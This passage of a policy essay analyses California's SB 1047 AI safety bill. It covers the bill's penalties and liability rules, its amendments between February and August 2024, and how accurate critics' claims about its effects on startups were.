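| Civil penalty on a developer | The violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety | 10% of the cost of the training computation for a first violation, 30% for later ones |
| Injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something | Any violation | Not a sum of money |
| Damages | The text added no condition, though a court would expect proof of a loss | None stated |
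| Penalty on a cluster operator | Any violation of the cluster rules | $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for later ones, $10 million in total for related violations |

For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum penalty would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. For the $200 million model in the example, the maximums would have been $20 million and $60 million. The bill set no minimum, so a court could have awarded far less. For a covered model made by fine-tuning, the maximum might have been as low as about $1 million if the court counted only the cost of the fine-tuning. These penalties would have applied only to violations from 2026 on.

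A violation that injured one person or damaged one building would have been enough to trigger a penalty, even if that harm was not a critical harm. A company that skipped its tests without causing harm would have owed no penalty unless the attorney general could show an imminent risk or threat to public safety.

The attorney general could still have sought an injunction against that company. The bill's clause on civil penalties requires actual harm or imminent risk, but its clause on injunctions does not. The Brookings commentary *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) wrongly states that the attorney general could sue only once a critical harm was imminent or had already occurred. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* correctly says that fines required harm and that the state could otherwise seek only an injunction.

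The bill's history supports his reading. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the March version allowed injunctions only in response to harm or an imminent risk, and the Assembly's privacy committee described the same limit in June. The final text applied that limit to penalties instead, and a judge would have had good reason to treat the change as deliberate.

An injunction could have hurt a developer much more than a penalty. Pillsbury pointed out that the state might get a model suspended until its developer complied. A company earning $1 billion a year from the model in the example would lose more than $20 million in revenue during an eight-day suspension, more than the maximum penalty for a first violation. But a judge would have had to agree that suspension was appropriate, and if the violation was something like a late audit, the judge might well have ordered the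 company to finish the audit instead.

Damages had no cap either. If a model helped someone cause $500 million in damage and a court held the developer responsible, the penalty might be $20 million, but the damages could in principle approach the full loss. The attorney general could also ask for punitive damages under the state's ordinary rule, which reserves them for malice, oppression or fraud. Courts could hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to escape liability, such as by putting the model into an empty subsidiary, and the arrangement would have kept the state from recovering what it was owed.

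### Reasonable care and existing negligence law

Section 1714 of California's Civil Code already holds everyone responsible for injuries that result from their lack of "ordinary care or skill", and it makes no exception for AI companies. The Daily Journal's *Legal liability concerns in artificial intelligence* explains that to win a negligence case against an AI company, a plaintiff must prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused foreseeable harm.

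Supporters of SB 1047 concluded that the bill changed little. Brookings argued that developers already had to take reasonable care, so the bill "largely clarifies" what that meant for the most advanced models. Under the bill, a court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with other developers' protocols, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks. No factor was conclusive, but a developer with a good protocol and careful records would at least have known what evidence to bring. Under ordinary negligence law, a developer learns this only after someone has sued.

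CalChamber saw "untenable liability risks" in the same text. It argued that existing law already punished people who did harm, and that "liability should rest with the user who intended to do harm". It also argued that a developer could not foresee or block everything someone might do with a model. Pillsbury also described SB 1047 as a law that would "place liability on the developers of AI models", without suggesting that developers were already liable.

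Supporters were largely right about the standard of care, since a court would have used the same basic test with or without the bill. But a negligence case involves more than the standard of care. If a customer uses a model to attack a water system, the developer can argue that it had no duty to protect strangers from that customer's crime, or that the crime, not the model, caused the damage. The California Legislature's analysis of AB 316, a 2025 bill on AI and liability, notes that when an AI system acts with some autonomy, a defendant may also argue that the people behind it are not responsible. How courts would resolve such arguments in a case about a frontier model is uncertain. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care against harms their models "materially enable", so a developer could no longer have told the attorney general that it had no duty to guard against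 other people's misuse. By settling that question in the state's favor, the bill would have added liability for a developer that might otherwise have won.

A negligence suit requires that someone has already been harmed, but SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek an order before anyone was hurt. The bill would also have required developers to publish a protocol, hire an auditor and report incidents within 72 hours. Negligence law imposes no such duties, so a careful developer could still have violated SB 1047 by filing late.

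Complying with SB 1047 would not have protected a developer from lawsuits under other laws. The bill's duties would have added to existing ones, and injured people would have kept all their rights to sue. They could not have sued under SB 1047 itself, but a violation might have helped them in a negligence case. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, courts presume negligence when a defendant breaks a law and thereby causes the kind of injury the law exists to prevent.

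Gabriel Weil, a law professor who reviewed the spring version of SB 1047 for Lawfare, found its rules reasonable but wanted to add strict liability, which would make developers pay for harm their models cause even when the developers were careful. SB 1047 never included strict liability, so a company that took every reasonable precaution and still enabled a catastrophe would have owed nothing under the bill for the catastrophe itself.

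The bill would have voided any contract term that shifted the liability it created for developers to customers in exchange for access to a model. A developer could not, for example, have used its terms of service to make a startup building on its model pay the developer's penalties. The developer could still have raised its prices to cover the risk, or refused customers whose plans seemed too legally risky.

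## How the bill changed between February and August 2024

Some of the best-known complaints about SB 1047 concerned rules that were no longer in the bill when it reached Newsom. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions: the one Wiener introduced on February 7, ten amended ones, and the enrolled text of September 3. The amendments removed the requirement for a sworn safety certificate and the plan for a new regulator, and tightened the definition of the models covered. They also added duties, including compulsory outside audits.

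### The March version

The March 20 version, the first that a committee analyzed, covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the cost. It also covered models that would probably perform about as well as those models on common benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. The benchmark criterion was meant to account for improvements in training methods, which allow the same amount of computation to produce a more capable model each year. The California Senate Judiciary Committee sympathized with this aim but found the definition unclear and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted.

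Under the California Senate's April text, a model could be covered if it matched the performance of a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Over time, this rule could have reached much smaller companies. If better methods halved the computation needed for that performance every year, a run of 1.25×10^25 operations would be enough by 2027. At $2 per chip-hour, that run would cost about $17 million.

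Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had, or might come close to having, a "hazardous capability", with a margin for safety and for later modifications. A capability was hazardous if it made disasters like the final text's critical harms significantly easier to cause. A positive determination exempted the developer from most of the bill's duties for that model. The developer had to certify the determination under penalty of perjury, so knowingly submitting a false certificate would have been a crime.

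The certificates would have gone to a Frontier Model Division, a new office in the state's Department of Technology. The Division would also have written safety standards, accredited auditors and advised the attorney general on possible violations. Developers would have had to follow its guidance along with federal guidance, industry best practices and the rules of standards organizations. The committee called this language "arguably overly vague".

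An industry coalition led by CalChamber argued that the determination put developers in "a perpetual catch-22", because they could not know what a model was capable of until they had trained it, but could not train it until they had determined that it was safe. The committee replied that the coalition had misread the bill, which only required developers to determine *whether* they could make a positive determination. The committee expected most to conclude that they could not. Those developers could still train their models once they had security measures, a shutdown capability and a written protocol in place.

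The committee was right about the wording, though a separate test in the bill did forbid training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Still, a positive determination before training was realistic mainly for companies behind the leaders. The Senate's February text let a developer make one if its model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model that was plainly harmless or already had a determination. A company training the world's most capable model could not make that comparison.

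### The changes that mattered

The dates below are those of the amended texts. "By June 5" means that a rule changed after the April 16 version and the change appears in the June 5 version.

| Date | Old rule | New rule | Whose objection it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 16 | Developers must decide before training whether they can make a positive safety determination | Developers may claim a "limited duty exemption" if they want one | CalChamber's coalition |
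| By June 5 | Covers models over 10^26 operations, or with similar expected performance | Covers models over 10^26 operations whose computation costs more than $100 million | The coalition and the Senate Judiciary Committee, which both found the definition unclear |
| By June 5 | A modified copy stays the original developer's responsibility, however heavily someone retrains it | Retraining with more than 25% of the original computation makes it a separate model | Critics of liability for other people's changes, such as the trade group Chamber of Progress |
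| June 20 | The 25% line | A fixed line of 3×10^25 operations | An Assembly committee's rewrite of the definitions |
| June 20 | Models judged safe are exempt | No exemption | CalChamber's "catch-22", and the committee's own doubts |
| June 20 | The Division answers to the Department of Technology | The Division answers to a five-member Board of Frontier Models | The committee, which wanted more accountability |
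| June 20 | Outside audits "as appropriate" | Compulsory outside audits from 2028 | The Future of Life Institute, a supporter |
| August 19 | A Frontier Model Division | No Division; the Government Operations Agency makes rules with a nine-member Board's approval | Anthropic and CalChamber |
| August 19 | Protocols must give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm | Developers must take "reasonable care" | Anthropic |
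| August 19 | Penalties possible before any harm | Penalties only after harm or an imminent risk | Anthropic |
| August 19–22 | No minimum cost for fine-tuning | A $10 million minimum | Anthropic |
| August 19–22 | Certification under penalty of perjury | A signed statement without the perjury clause | Anthropic and defenders of open models |

### Fewer models, but no exemption

Wiener's April rewording did not satisfy CalChamber, which repeated the catch-22 objection almost word for word in June. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed that it was confusing to make developers assess a model before it existed. The committee also thought the exemption contradicted the bill's premise that models above the threshold were inherently risky, and it removed the exemption.

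CalChamber had succeeded in getting the rule it attacked removed, but every developer of a covered model now had to carry out the full list of duties. Wiener accepted the committee's amendments at a hearing on June 18, recorded in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). Ronak Daylami, speaking for CalChamber, called them the most substantial changes so far but remained strongly opposed. She objected in particular to the Division's new power to change the computation threshold.

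The $100 million floor had been added a little earlier. Some supporters of regulation thought that limiting the bill to the best-financed models weakened its purpose and would shorten its useful life, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, hoped the floor would make little practical difference. He expected that by 2026 a company spending only $100 million would be training a smaller model than others had already trained, so it could have claimed the exemption anyway. But the exemption was removed within about two weeks of the June 5 text, leaving the floor as the main protection for cheaper models from the full list of duties.

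The cost floor stayed at $100 million in the July 3 version, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), and in the final text. While the bill was in the legislature, most of the pressure was to narrow the definition, although critics feared it would keep widening. That is only weak evidence about what would have happened after enactment, because opponents have the most leverage while a bill's author still needs votes.

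The bill also needed a rule for deciding when a modified model became someone else's responsibility. An earlier version set the threshold at 25% of the computing power used to train the original model. A later version replaced this with a fixed threshold of 3×10^25 operations. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the two thresholds were close, since 25% was 2.5×10^25. For a model trained with 5×10^26, 25% was 1.25×10^26, about four times the fixed threshold. The change therefore helped the developers of the largest models, because responsibility passed to whoever retrained them after much less retraining.

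Even so, the Assembly committee doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of every copy fine-tuned with fewer than 3×10^25 operations. OpenAI had said that fine-tuning began to change a model's behavior after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at about 200,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. The committee also cited leaked and possibly unreliable specifications that said OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. The fine-tuning threshold, nearly a third of the bill's main threshold, therefore did not show how little retraining could make a safe model dangerous, and the committee wanted the Division to revise it as evidence came in.

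Some of the June amendments made the bill stricter. The previous version had required developers to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The committee thought this might only mean trying not to release it, so it wrote an outright prohibition. The committee also closed a loophole that would have let a developer copy its own model onto other hardware and call the copy an exempt derivative.

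The audit requirement came from the bill's supporters. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, had told the Senate committee that large companies "should not be grading their own homework". The June version would have required developers, starting in 2028, to get an auditor's certificate before releasing a model. The final version moved the first audits up to 2026 but allowed developers to release models without a certificate.

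The committee helped developers of open-weight models by narrowing the shutdown duty. In February, "full shutdown" had covered every copy and derivative in the "custody, control, or possession of a person", and "a person" could have meant anyone. The new definition covered only derivatives the developer controlled. The committee also explained that companies could build the shutdown capability into their hardware instead of the model.

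### Anthropic's July letter

On July 23, Anthropic, one of the few developers the bill would have covered, wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee (Anthropic, 2024). The company said it did not support the bill as it stood. It would support the bill if the legislature made all the changes Anthropic proposed, and might or might not if it made only some of them.

Anthropic's main complaint was that the state could penalize a company for an inadequate safety plan before anything had gone wrong. Its leaders had spent months writing the company's own plan, and they still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. Anthropic doubted that a new state agency with no experience building large AI models would do better. It thought the state should require companies to publish a plan, let them decide what it contained, and punish them for lying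 about it. It also thought a developer should share liability if a defect in its plan contributed to a catastrophe.

CalChamber wanted the person who misused a model, rather than its developer, to be liable. Anthropic disagreed in its letter, comparing AI models with laptops. A laptop maker cannot stop a terrorist from using its product to plan an attack, so courts would be right not to blame it. But a developer can, in principle, train an AI model to refuse, so Anthropic concluded that developers have a duty to look for catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps to prevent them.

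Liability after the event is a weak safeguard because a company cannot pay for damage far larger than everything it owns, and compensation does little for people who have died. The Senate Judiciary Committee had quoted a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that waiting for concrete harms would "almost certainly result in regulation being too late". Anthropic's plan only partly addressed this concern, by letting the state act early against an imminent catastrophic risk.

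The legislature adopted some of Anthropic's proposals in August, in whole or in part.

| What Anthropic asked for | What the final text did |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished it, but moved some of its powers to the Government Operations Agency |
| Let the state raise the threshold for covered models | Let the agency raise or lower the computation thresholds |
| Before any harm, enforce only the duty to publish and follow a plan, honesty about it, and protection against imminent catastrophe | Limited penalties to harm or imminent risk, but allowed injunctions for any violation |
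| Make the quality of the plan a factor in judging "reasonable care" | Adopted |
| Drop the references to perjury | Adopted |
| Treat a fine-tuned model as new above $10 million or 10% of the original's cost, whichever is greater | Adopted the $10 million, but not the 10% |
| Drop the vague catch-all category of critical harm | Kept it |
| Drop the checks on cloud customers | Kept them |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Kept the 72-hour deadline |
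| Remove contractors from the whistleblower rules | Kept them |

The 10% threshold would have mattered for the most expensive models. If the original model had cost $500 million, someone could have spent up to $50 million fine-tuning it before taking on a developer's duties.

### What August changed

Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account (Los Angeles Times, 2024). The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" altered the standard a developer would have had to meet. Suppose a company runs every test that experts know of, and the results are inconclusive. It has probably taken care in its testing, but it can't assure anyone that the model is safe. That alone might have made its protocol fail under the earlier wording. A court applying the later wording would have looked mainly at how the company had behaved, although the bill still banned releasing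 a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

Earlier versions of the bill required developers to name specific tests that would be sufficient to give reasonable assurance. Anthropic had pointed out that a training run can last months, so nobody could list every test in full detail before it started. The enrolled text required "a testing procedure" instead.

The bill's opponents gained less on enforcement than it might seem. An earlier version required harm or imminent risk for an injunction, while the final text required it for penalties instead. In its review of the August amendments, Anthropic wrote that the attorney general "retains" the broad power to seek injunctions. This suggests that the power was added in the July 3 amendments, after the Assembly's judiciary committee had worked on enforcement, and that the August amendments didn't change it.

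Amendments removed the Frontier Model Division from the bill but left a good deal of its power with the Government Operations Agency. *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, a post on From the New World, a newsletter hostile to the bill, claims that the Division was "eliminated in name only" and that the legislature had just renamed it the Board of Frontier Models. The post is wrong about the renaming, because the Board had been in the text since June as the Division's supervisor.

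The same post welcomes the end of criminal liability and says that earlier versions would have meant "arresting researchers for publishing open source models". The perjury clause punished false sworn statements about a model, not publication of the model. By March the bill also protected a developer that made an honest mistake in its determination, if it reported the error within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it complied. Even so, a researcher might reasonably have hesitated to swear to what a new kind of model could not do.

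### Which critics moved

In a letter to Newsom on August 21, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill was now about halfway between the original and Anthropic's proposal, and that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs" (Anthropic, 2024). He said the company was not certain of this, and the letter did not ask Newsom to sign. Amodei thought companies like his could manage the compliance burden. He still worried that injunctions were "a vector for overreach" and that auditors, who had to check compliance with every part of the bill, might be distracted from its core safety provisions.

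House Science Committee Democrats criticized the bill in a letter to Newsom on August 15. Four days later, in a letter to the Assembly speaker, they acknowledged that the amendments had added flexibility and clarity but still saw "substantial problems" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). From the New World quotes Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, as still objecting that the bill had little evidence behind it, set arbitrary thresholds, made developers liable for what others did with open models, and addressed dangers that were the federal government's responsibility.

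On August 22, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed, saying its requirements were premature and duplicated federal efforts. In its coverage of Anthropic's letter, ThePrint listed Google, Meta and OpenAI among the bill's critics and reported OpenAI's argument that regulation should come from the federal government.

Anthropic had predicted that a narrower bill would attract broader support. It argued in July that most of the opposition came from provisions the bill did not need, and in August it criticized the bill's proponents for recognizing this "very late in the process". The prediction mostly failed, at least in the few weeks left before the vote. Wiener could delete a perjury clause or raise a threshold, but no amendment to a California bill would have satisfied opponents who wanted Congress to act, or who thought developers should never be held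 responsible for other people's crimes. The number of votes against the bill grew, but it might have grown more without the amendments.

### Repaired or hollowed out

The case that the legislature repaired the bill rests mostly on its removal of judgments nobody could have made with confidence: which models matched the 2024 frontier on unnamed benchmarks, and what a model that didn't yet exist would be unable to do. Relying on such judgments would have given cautious companies a reason to stay away even if they were in no danger of breaking the law. The later bill required things a company could do, such as writing a plan, publishing it and letting an auditor check it. Mowshowitz, who had called the June version weakened, described the August one in his guide to the bill as "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get."

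On another reading, these repairs also removed much of the pressure to comply. Suppose a company spent $100 million, excluding labor, on a covered model and quietly skipped its safety tests without causing harm. Under the March version, it would have risked a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation, and an executive who knowingly certified that the tests had been done would have risked prosecution. Under the August version, it would usually have risked a court order but no fine, and only if the attorney general found out. The audits and whistleblower protections made discovery more likely, so the bill still gave companies reason to comply.

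The $10 million minimum for fine-tuning meant that the bill's definition of a derivative no longer clearly covered cheap fine-tuning, which had worried the Assembly committee in June. Under the June version, if someone cheaply fine-tuned a copy of a covered model to remove its safeguards, the copy still counted as a derivative, and the original developer had to guard against the harm it might do. In the final text, a copy fine-tuned for $10 million or less no longer counted unless someone had also changed it in another way. The developer would still have had to explain how its tests dealt with later modifications, and the state could have argued that releasing the original model had materially enabled the harm.

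## The claim that it would crush startups

Some of the fiercest opposition to SB 1047 came from people who invest in startups. In June 2024, Y Combinator, which funds and coaches very young companies, sent legislators a letter against the bill. More than 130 founders signed it, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill* quotes the letter's argument that liability for misuse would discourage investment in AI research, because developers cannot predict everything people will do with their models.

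Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, made a longer case against the bill in a letter to Wiener on August 2. Four days later, Li (2024) predicted in an essay for Fortune magazine that the bill would do the most harm to universities, the public sector and "little tech". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought it would put an end to open models, after which "AI start-ups will just die". Lovely (2024) quotes him in *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* and points out that Andreessen Horowitz had recently backed Li's startup. But the bill's supporters included several AI startups and Simon Last, a cofounder of the software company Notion (Fortune, 2024).

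Critics made some claims about what the bill required, which readers can check against its text. In their other claims, they predicted how startups would fare once the largest developers had to comply.

### Whether startups were covered

SB 1047's exemption for cheap models covered nearly every startup, although the bill had no exemption for startups as such. Zvi Mowshowitz explained in his guide that a company had no duties, apart from some whistleblower rules, if it spent less than $100 million on computation for a new model, spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model and ran no giant computing cluster.

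The venture capital industry's own figures show that most startups were far from that line. The National Venture Capital Association's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) reported that more than 850 California AI startups had raised $31 billion so far that year. That is an average of about $36 million each to cover computing, salaries, rent and all other expenses. A few very large deals probably raise the average, so the typical startup would have had much less.

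Andreessen Horowitz nevertheless claimed that training costs "routinely exceed" $100 million for even early-stage AI startups, but it named no company. Its evidence was that many startups had raised well over $100 million to pay for training, but the bill counted the computation for a single model, not the funds a company had raised. Li's startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024). At $2 per chip-hour, the rate in the earlier worked example, the smallest run above 10^26 operations would have cost $139 million, or 60% of what World Labs had raised.

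The firm also wrote that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model "in any way." That was wrong, because the original developer was responsible for any duties covering a modified copy unless a startup's own fine-tuning crossed the threshold.

Another mistake made the bill appear to cover existing models. Andreessen Horowitz counted three models that exceeded the fine-tuning threshold of 3×10^25 operations (Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4) and expected the number to at least triple within a year. But developers had trained all three from scratch, and the fine-tuning threshold applied only to further training of a model the bill already covered. No such model existed, so the correct count was zero.

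Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* argued that the bill discriminated against startups because it was harder on original models than on derivatives, which the group said large companies favor. But it is usually large companies that can afford to train original models, while most startups adapt existing ones.

The critics had a stronger case against earlier versions of the bill. Before June, it had no dollar minimum, and it could cover a model that matched the performance of a much larger one. From the New World's *Block SB 1047* correctly objected that this performance test undercut the promise that only large companies would be affected. Li wrote after the dollar minimum was in place, but she had a narrower point about universities, which would also have become covered developers if governments had given them enough money to train frontier models.

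Andreessen Horowitz's claim that the bill applied to fine-tuning whatever it cost is harder to judge. Brookings lists it among the misrepresentations, but in early August the fine-tuning threshold had no dollar minimum. The firm was right about the wording but exaggerated its effect, since a run of 3×10^25 operations would have cost about $42 million in the worked example.

Other critics attacked text that was no longer in the bill. On August 6, NVCA objected that developers would have to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. That phrase comes from the spring version, preserved in California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Assembly's privacy committee had removed that requirement almost seven weeks before NVCA wrote.

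Wiener (2024) replied to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz on July 1. Y Combinator had claimed that courts could apply the bill to "pedestrian software" or to Google's search algorithm. Wiener answered that the bill defined AI much as President Biden's executive order did, and that its thresholds targeted only the largest models. He also pointed out that any developer, large or small, could already be sued if its model contributed to harm.

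Wiener's letter was also wrong to say that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". According to the Assembly's privacy committee, the June text also allowed the state to act against an imminent risk, and it did not require the harm to be a catastrophe. Founders who relied on the letter would have underestimated what the state could do to a covered developer, though very few of them would have become covered developers.

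### Whether founders could go to jail

The Y Combinator letter said that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". This claim referred to a clause, later deleted, that required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury.

Wiener called the claim "categorically false" and a scare tactic. Perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so an honest mistake doesn't qualify. Brookings agreed and quoted California's standard, which requires the defendant to have declared information true while knowing it was false.

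A developer commits perjury only if it swears to something it knows is untrue. Chamber of Progress, a critic of the bill, quotes the policy researcher Dean Ball, who imagined a hacker asking a chatbot to write a professional-sounding email and using it to steal passwords from a wastewater plant. Ball suggested that the developer might be investigated for perjury, but failing to foresee how the hacker would use the email would not meet that standard.

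Andreessen Horowitz made a better argument. It accepted that perjury has to be willful, but pointed out that officers would be swearing to estimates, such as how severe a model's harms might be and how likely its safety protocol was to fail. An officer who left out a remote danger might worry that a prosecutor would later call the omission deliberate, especially if an employee had once raised it in an email. Brookings acknowledged that some people feared an ambitious prosecutor, but noted that perjury charges are rare and convictions rarer. So an honest executive at a covered developer had some reason to fear an investigation, but this doesn't support the claim that founders would go to jail for failing to foresee a crime.

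The Legislature deleted the perjury clause in August, after both letters, so the jail claim no longer had any basis in the bill. Andreessen Horowitz had also predicted that lawyers would tell officers to list every conceivable risk, which would make the statements less useful. It cited research on financial reports that found analysts made worse decisions when companies disclosed too much. The final text still required a signed assessment of possible harms, so officers would still have had an incentive to list too many risks, though a weaker one.

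The following year, the legislature included an explicit exemption for honest mistakes in SB 53. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the law's ban on false statements does not apply to statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.

### Whether companies could escape by leaving

Y Combinator argued that the bill would not apply to companies outside California, giving AI firms a "massive incentive" to move. Geek News Central's *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento* (2024) quotes a warning that even a small shift of startups to other states could damage California's budget, which depends heavily on capital gains taxes.

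Wiener replied that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever its headquarters were. Andreessen Horowitz then pointed out that the bill didn't say so. The final definition of a developer doesn't mention doing business in California either. Courts presume that a state's laws stop at its borders, so a company that trained its models in Texas could have argued that the bill's requirements before training did not apply to it. That argument would have been much weaker for releasing a model to customers in California, because the release would take place there.

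Moving would therefore have helped mainly companies that were also willing to give up Californian customers. Companies sometimes withhold products from a market. Andreessen Horowitz cited Apple and Meta, which had announced that they would keep some AI products out of the European Union, although Apple's reason was an EU law on large technology companies, not an AI safety rule. An ordinary startup would have had no duties under the bill, so it would have left only if it expected to become a covered developer or mistakenly believed it already was one.

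### How startups might have paid without being covered

The forecast does not depend on those mistakes, because a law can hurt a startup that uses a covered model even if it doesn't regulate the startup. Engine (2024), a nonprofit that lobbies for startups, made this case more carefully than the investors did. It did not dispute that the bill would at first apply to very few developers, but argued that focusing on this ignored how the bill would change everyone's incentives.

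The burden would spread to startups most directly through higher prices. Suppose a developer spends $20 million a year on compliance and earns $1 billion a year from the model. If it passes on every dollar, its prices rise by 2%, and a startup that spends $200,000 a year on the model pays $4,000 more. Such increases would threaten many startups only if compliance cost far more or model fees made up most of a startup's spending. None of the letters from Andreessen Horowitz, NVCA and Engine gives a figure for the cost of compliance.

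The final text did little to protect startups as customers. The June version would have required developers to publish a uniform price schedule for access to covered models, and would have banned unlawful discrimination in price or access. The enrolled text from the California Senate has neither rule. Its ban on shifting liability to customers by contract would not have stopped a developer from turning away a startup whose product looked legally risky. Andreessen Horowitz warned that a court order to shut down a model would cut off every company built on it. The bill required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, but that would not have protected a startup selling an app. A shutdown would do much less harm to a startup if another model were available and the startup could switch to it quickly.

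Engine thought the bill might reduce the number of companies developing large models. Startups benefit when developers compete on price and quality, and if legal risk persuaded some developers to give up, the rest could charge more and improve their models more slowly. The argument assumes that some developers were so close to quitting that the bill would make them do it. That is hard to believe of a company already spending hundreds of millions of dollars on each model, but easier to believe of one still deciding whether to enter the market. Engine expected this effect mainly because the bill required developers to judge a model's safety before training it, a requirement that was removed in June. The bill still provided for audits, lawsuits and possible injunctions. Startups could still have used every model below its thresholds, which in 2024 meant every publicly known model. They risked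 having less choice among better models later, and Engine expected free models to suffer most.

Andreessen Horowitz added that the bill would favor big technology companies because they have "armies of lawyers" while startups must hire expensive outside firms. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* answers that none of those big companies publicly supported the bill. This is evidence that they didn't want it as a barrier to competitors, but it could still have become one, since a rule that costs a large company money can cost its smaller rivals proportionally more.

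Investors might also have pulled back. Venture capital funds make much of their profit from a few companies that grow very large, so a burden that falls only on successful AI developers can affect what investors will pay for a stake in a tiny one. If an investor sees a 1% chance that a startup will someday train covered models, and expects the bill would then cost it $50 million in all, the expected cost is $500,000. That is about 1.4% of the $36 million that the average startup in NVCA's figures had raised. An investor might notice that cost but would rarely abandon a deal over it. The estimate would be too low if investors worried mainly about damages, which the bill did not cap, though they already faced some of that risk under negligence law.

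Investors can also react to a law they have misunderstood. *SB 1047 What You Need to Know With Anjney Midha*, an interview published by Andreessen Horowitz, describes founders and investors as feeling "blindsided" by the bill. A founder who believed the jail claim might have started a different kind of company or gone elsewhere. That loss would have been real, even though the bill's opponents would have caused part of it by describing the bill inaccurately. The effect would probably have faded as lawyers told their clients that the law did not apply to them.

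Growing startups would have faced a different problem, because the duties began all at once. The developer of a model that used more than 10^26 operations would have had no duties if the computation cost $99 million and all of them if it cost $101 million, with no lighter version for a first-time developer. If compliance cost $5 million a year, that extra $2 million of computation would have added $7 million to the developer's costs in the first year. A company near the $100 million threshold would have been tempted to stop just short of it, but one planning a $300 million run would not have changed its plans for that reason. This effect would have held back a few startups at a particular stage of growth, and the legislature could have reduced it by phasing in the duties.

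Falling computing costs mostly weaken the critics' case. Andreessen Horowitz compared the thresholds to export controls from the 1990s, which defined a supercomputer by its speed and would now apply to a smartphone. That is a fair criticism of a rule based on computation alone, as SB 1047 was in the spring. Once the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million, cheaper computing would have freed developers from it. More companies might still have come under the bill over time, but only by spending that much on a model, which a small company would not do by accident.

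Engine replied that lawmakers could later lower the threshold, and compared the bill to the federal income tax, which reached more people over time. The state agency could not have changed the $100 million minimum, but the legislature could have. The Assembly's privacy committee had already written that the cost threshold "may need to be updated through legislative action" if training with 10^26 operations became cheaper than $100 million and such models proved broadly capable of causing critical harm. Critics could reasonably take that as a sign that lawmakers might lower the threshold. But doing so would have required another vote in both houses and, by the committee's account, evidence that cheaper models were dangerous.

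### The startup that SB 1047 would have covered

Supporters often said that the bill applied only to big companies. Wiener's letter described its targets as "only large labs, not startups". Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, was more careful. He wrote in CalMatters' *California shouldn’t buy Big Tech talking point that AI regulation will hurt innovation* that the bill would mean "business as usual" for most startups. Coverage depended on what a developer spent on a model, and some startups spend a great deal before they earn anything.

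Suppose a two-year-old company has raised $500 million, has $5 million in annual revenue, and trains a model with 1.2×10^26 operations. At $2 per chip-hour, the computation would cost $167 million, so SB 1047 would have covered the model and given the company the same duties as Google. If compliance cost $5 million a year, that would equal 3% of the cost of the training run but all of the company's revenue. The maximum penalty for a first violation, $16.7 million, would be more than three years' revenue.

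Lovely thought it absurd to claim that a startup could afford to train one of the most expensive models in history but not to carry out basic safety practices. He is right about the cost, because the company's investors would know about the duties in advance and could invest $505 million instead of $500 million. Andreessen Horowitz had argued that well-funded AI startups spend most of their money on computing and have little left for lawyers, but that is how they choose to spend it under current law.

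Delay is a more serious danger for such a company. If it spends $15 million a month and a court holds up its only product for three months, it loses $45 million and perhaps its next round of funding, whereas Google could wait out the delay. A judge might consider this before issuing an order, but the bill did not require judges to treat a startup differently.

Among developers of known models, xAI comes closest to this case, though few people would call a company founded by Elon Musk "little tech." It was less than two years old when it released Grok-3. Epoch's outside estimate of the computation implies a cost of about $639 million at the $2 rate.

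One reason to cover the imaginary startup was that a model's ability to help someone build a weapon does not depend on how much its developer earns. A young company may also have weaker security than an established one. Under SB 53, the startup would avoid most of the law's duties and publish a less demanding transparency report because its revenue is below $500 million, unless its affiliates' revenue pushed the total over that line. A revenue test protects the startup by leaving a potentially dangerous model under lighter rules, so lawmakers have to weigh the startup's finances against the model's risks.

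### What funding figures can show

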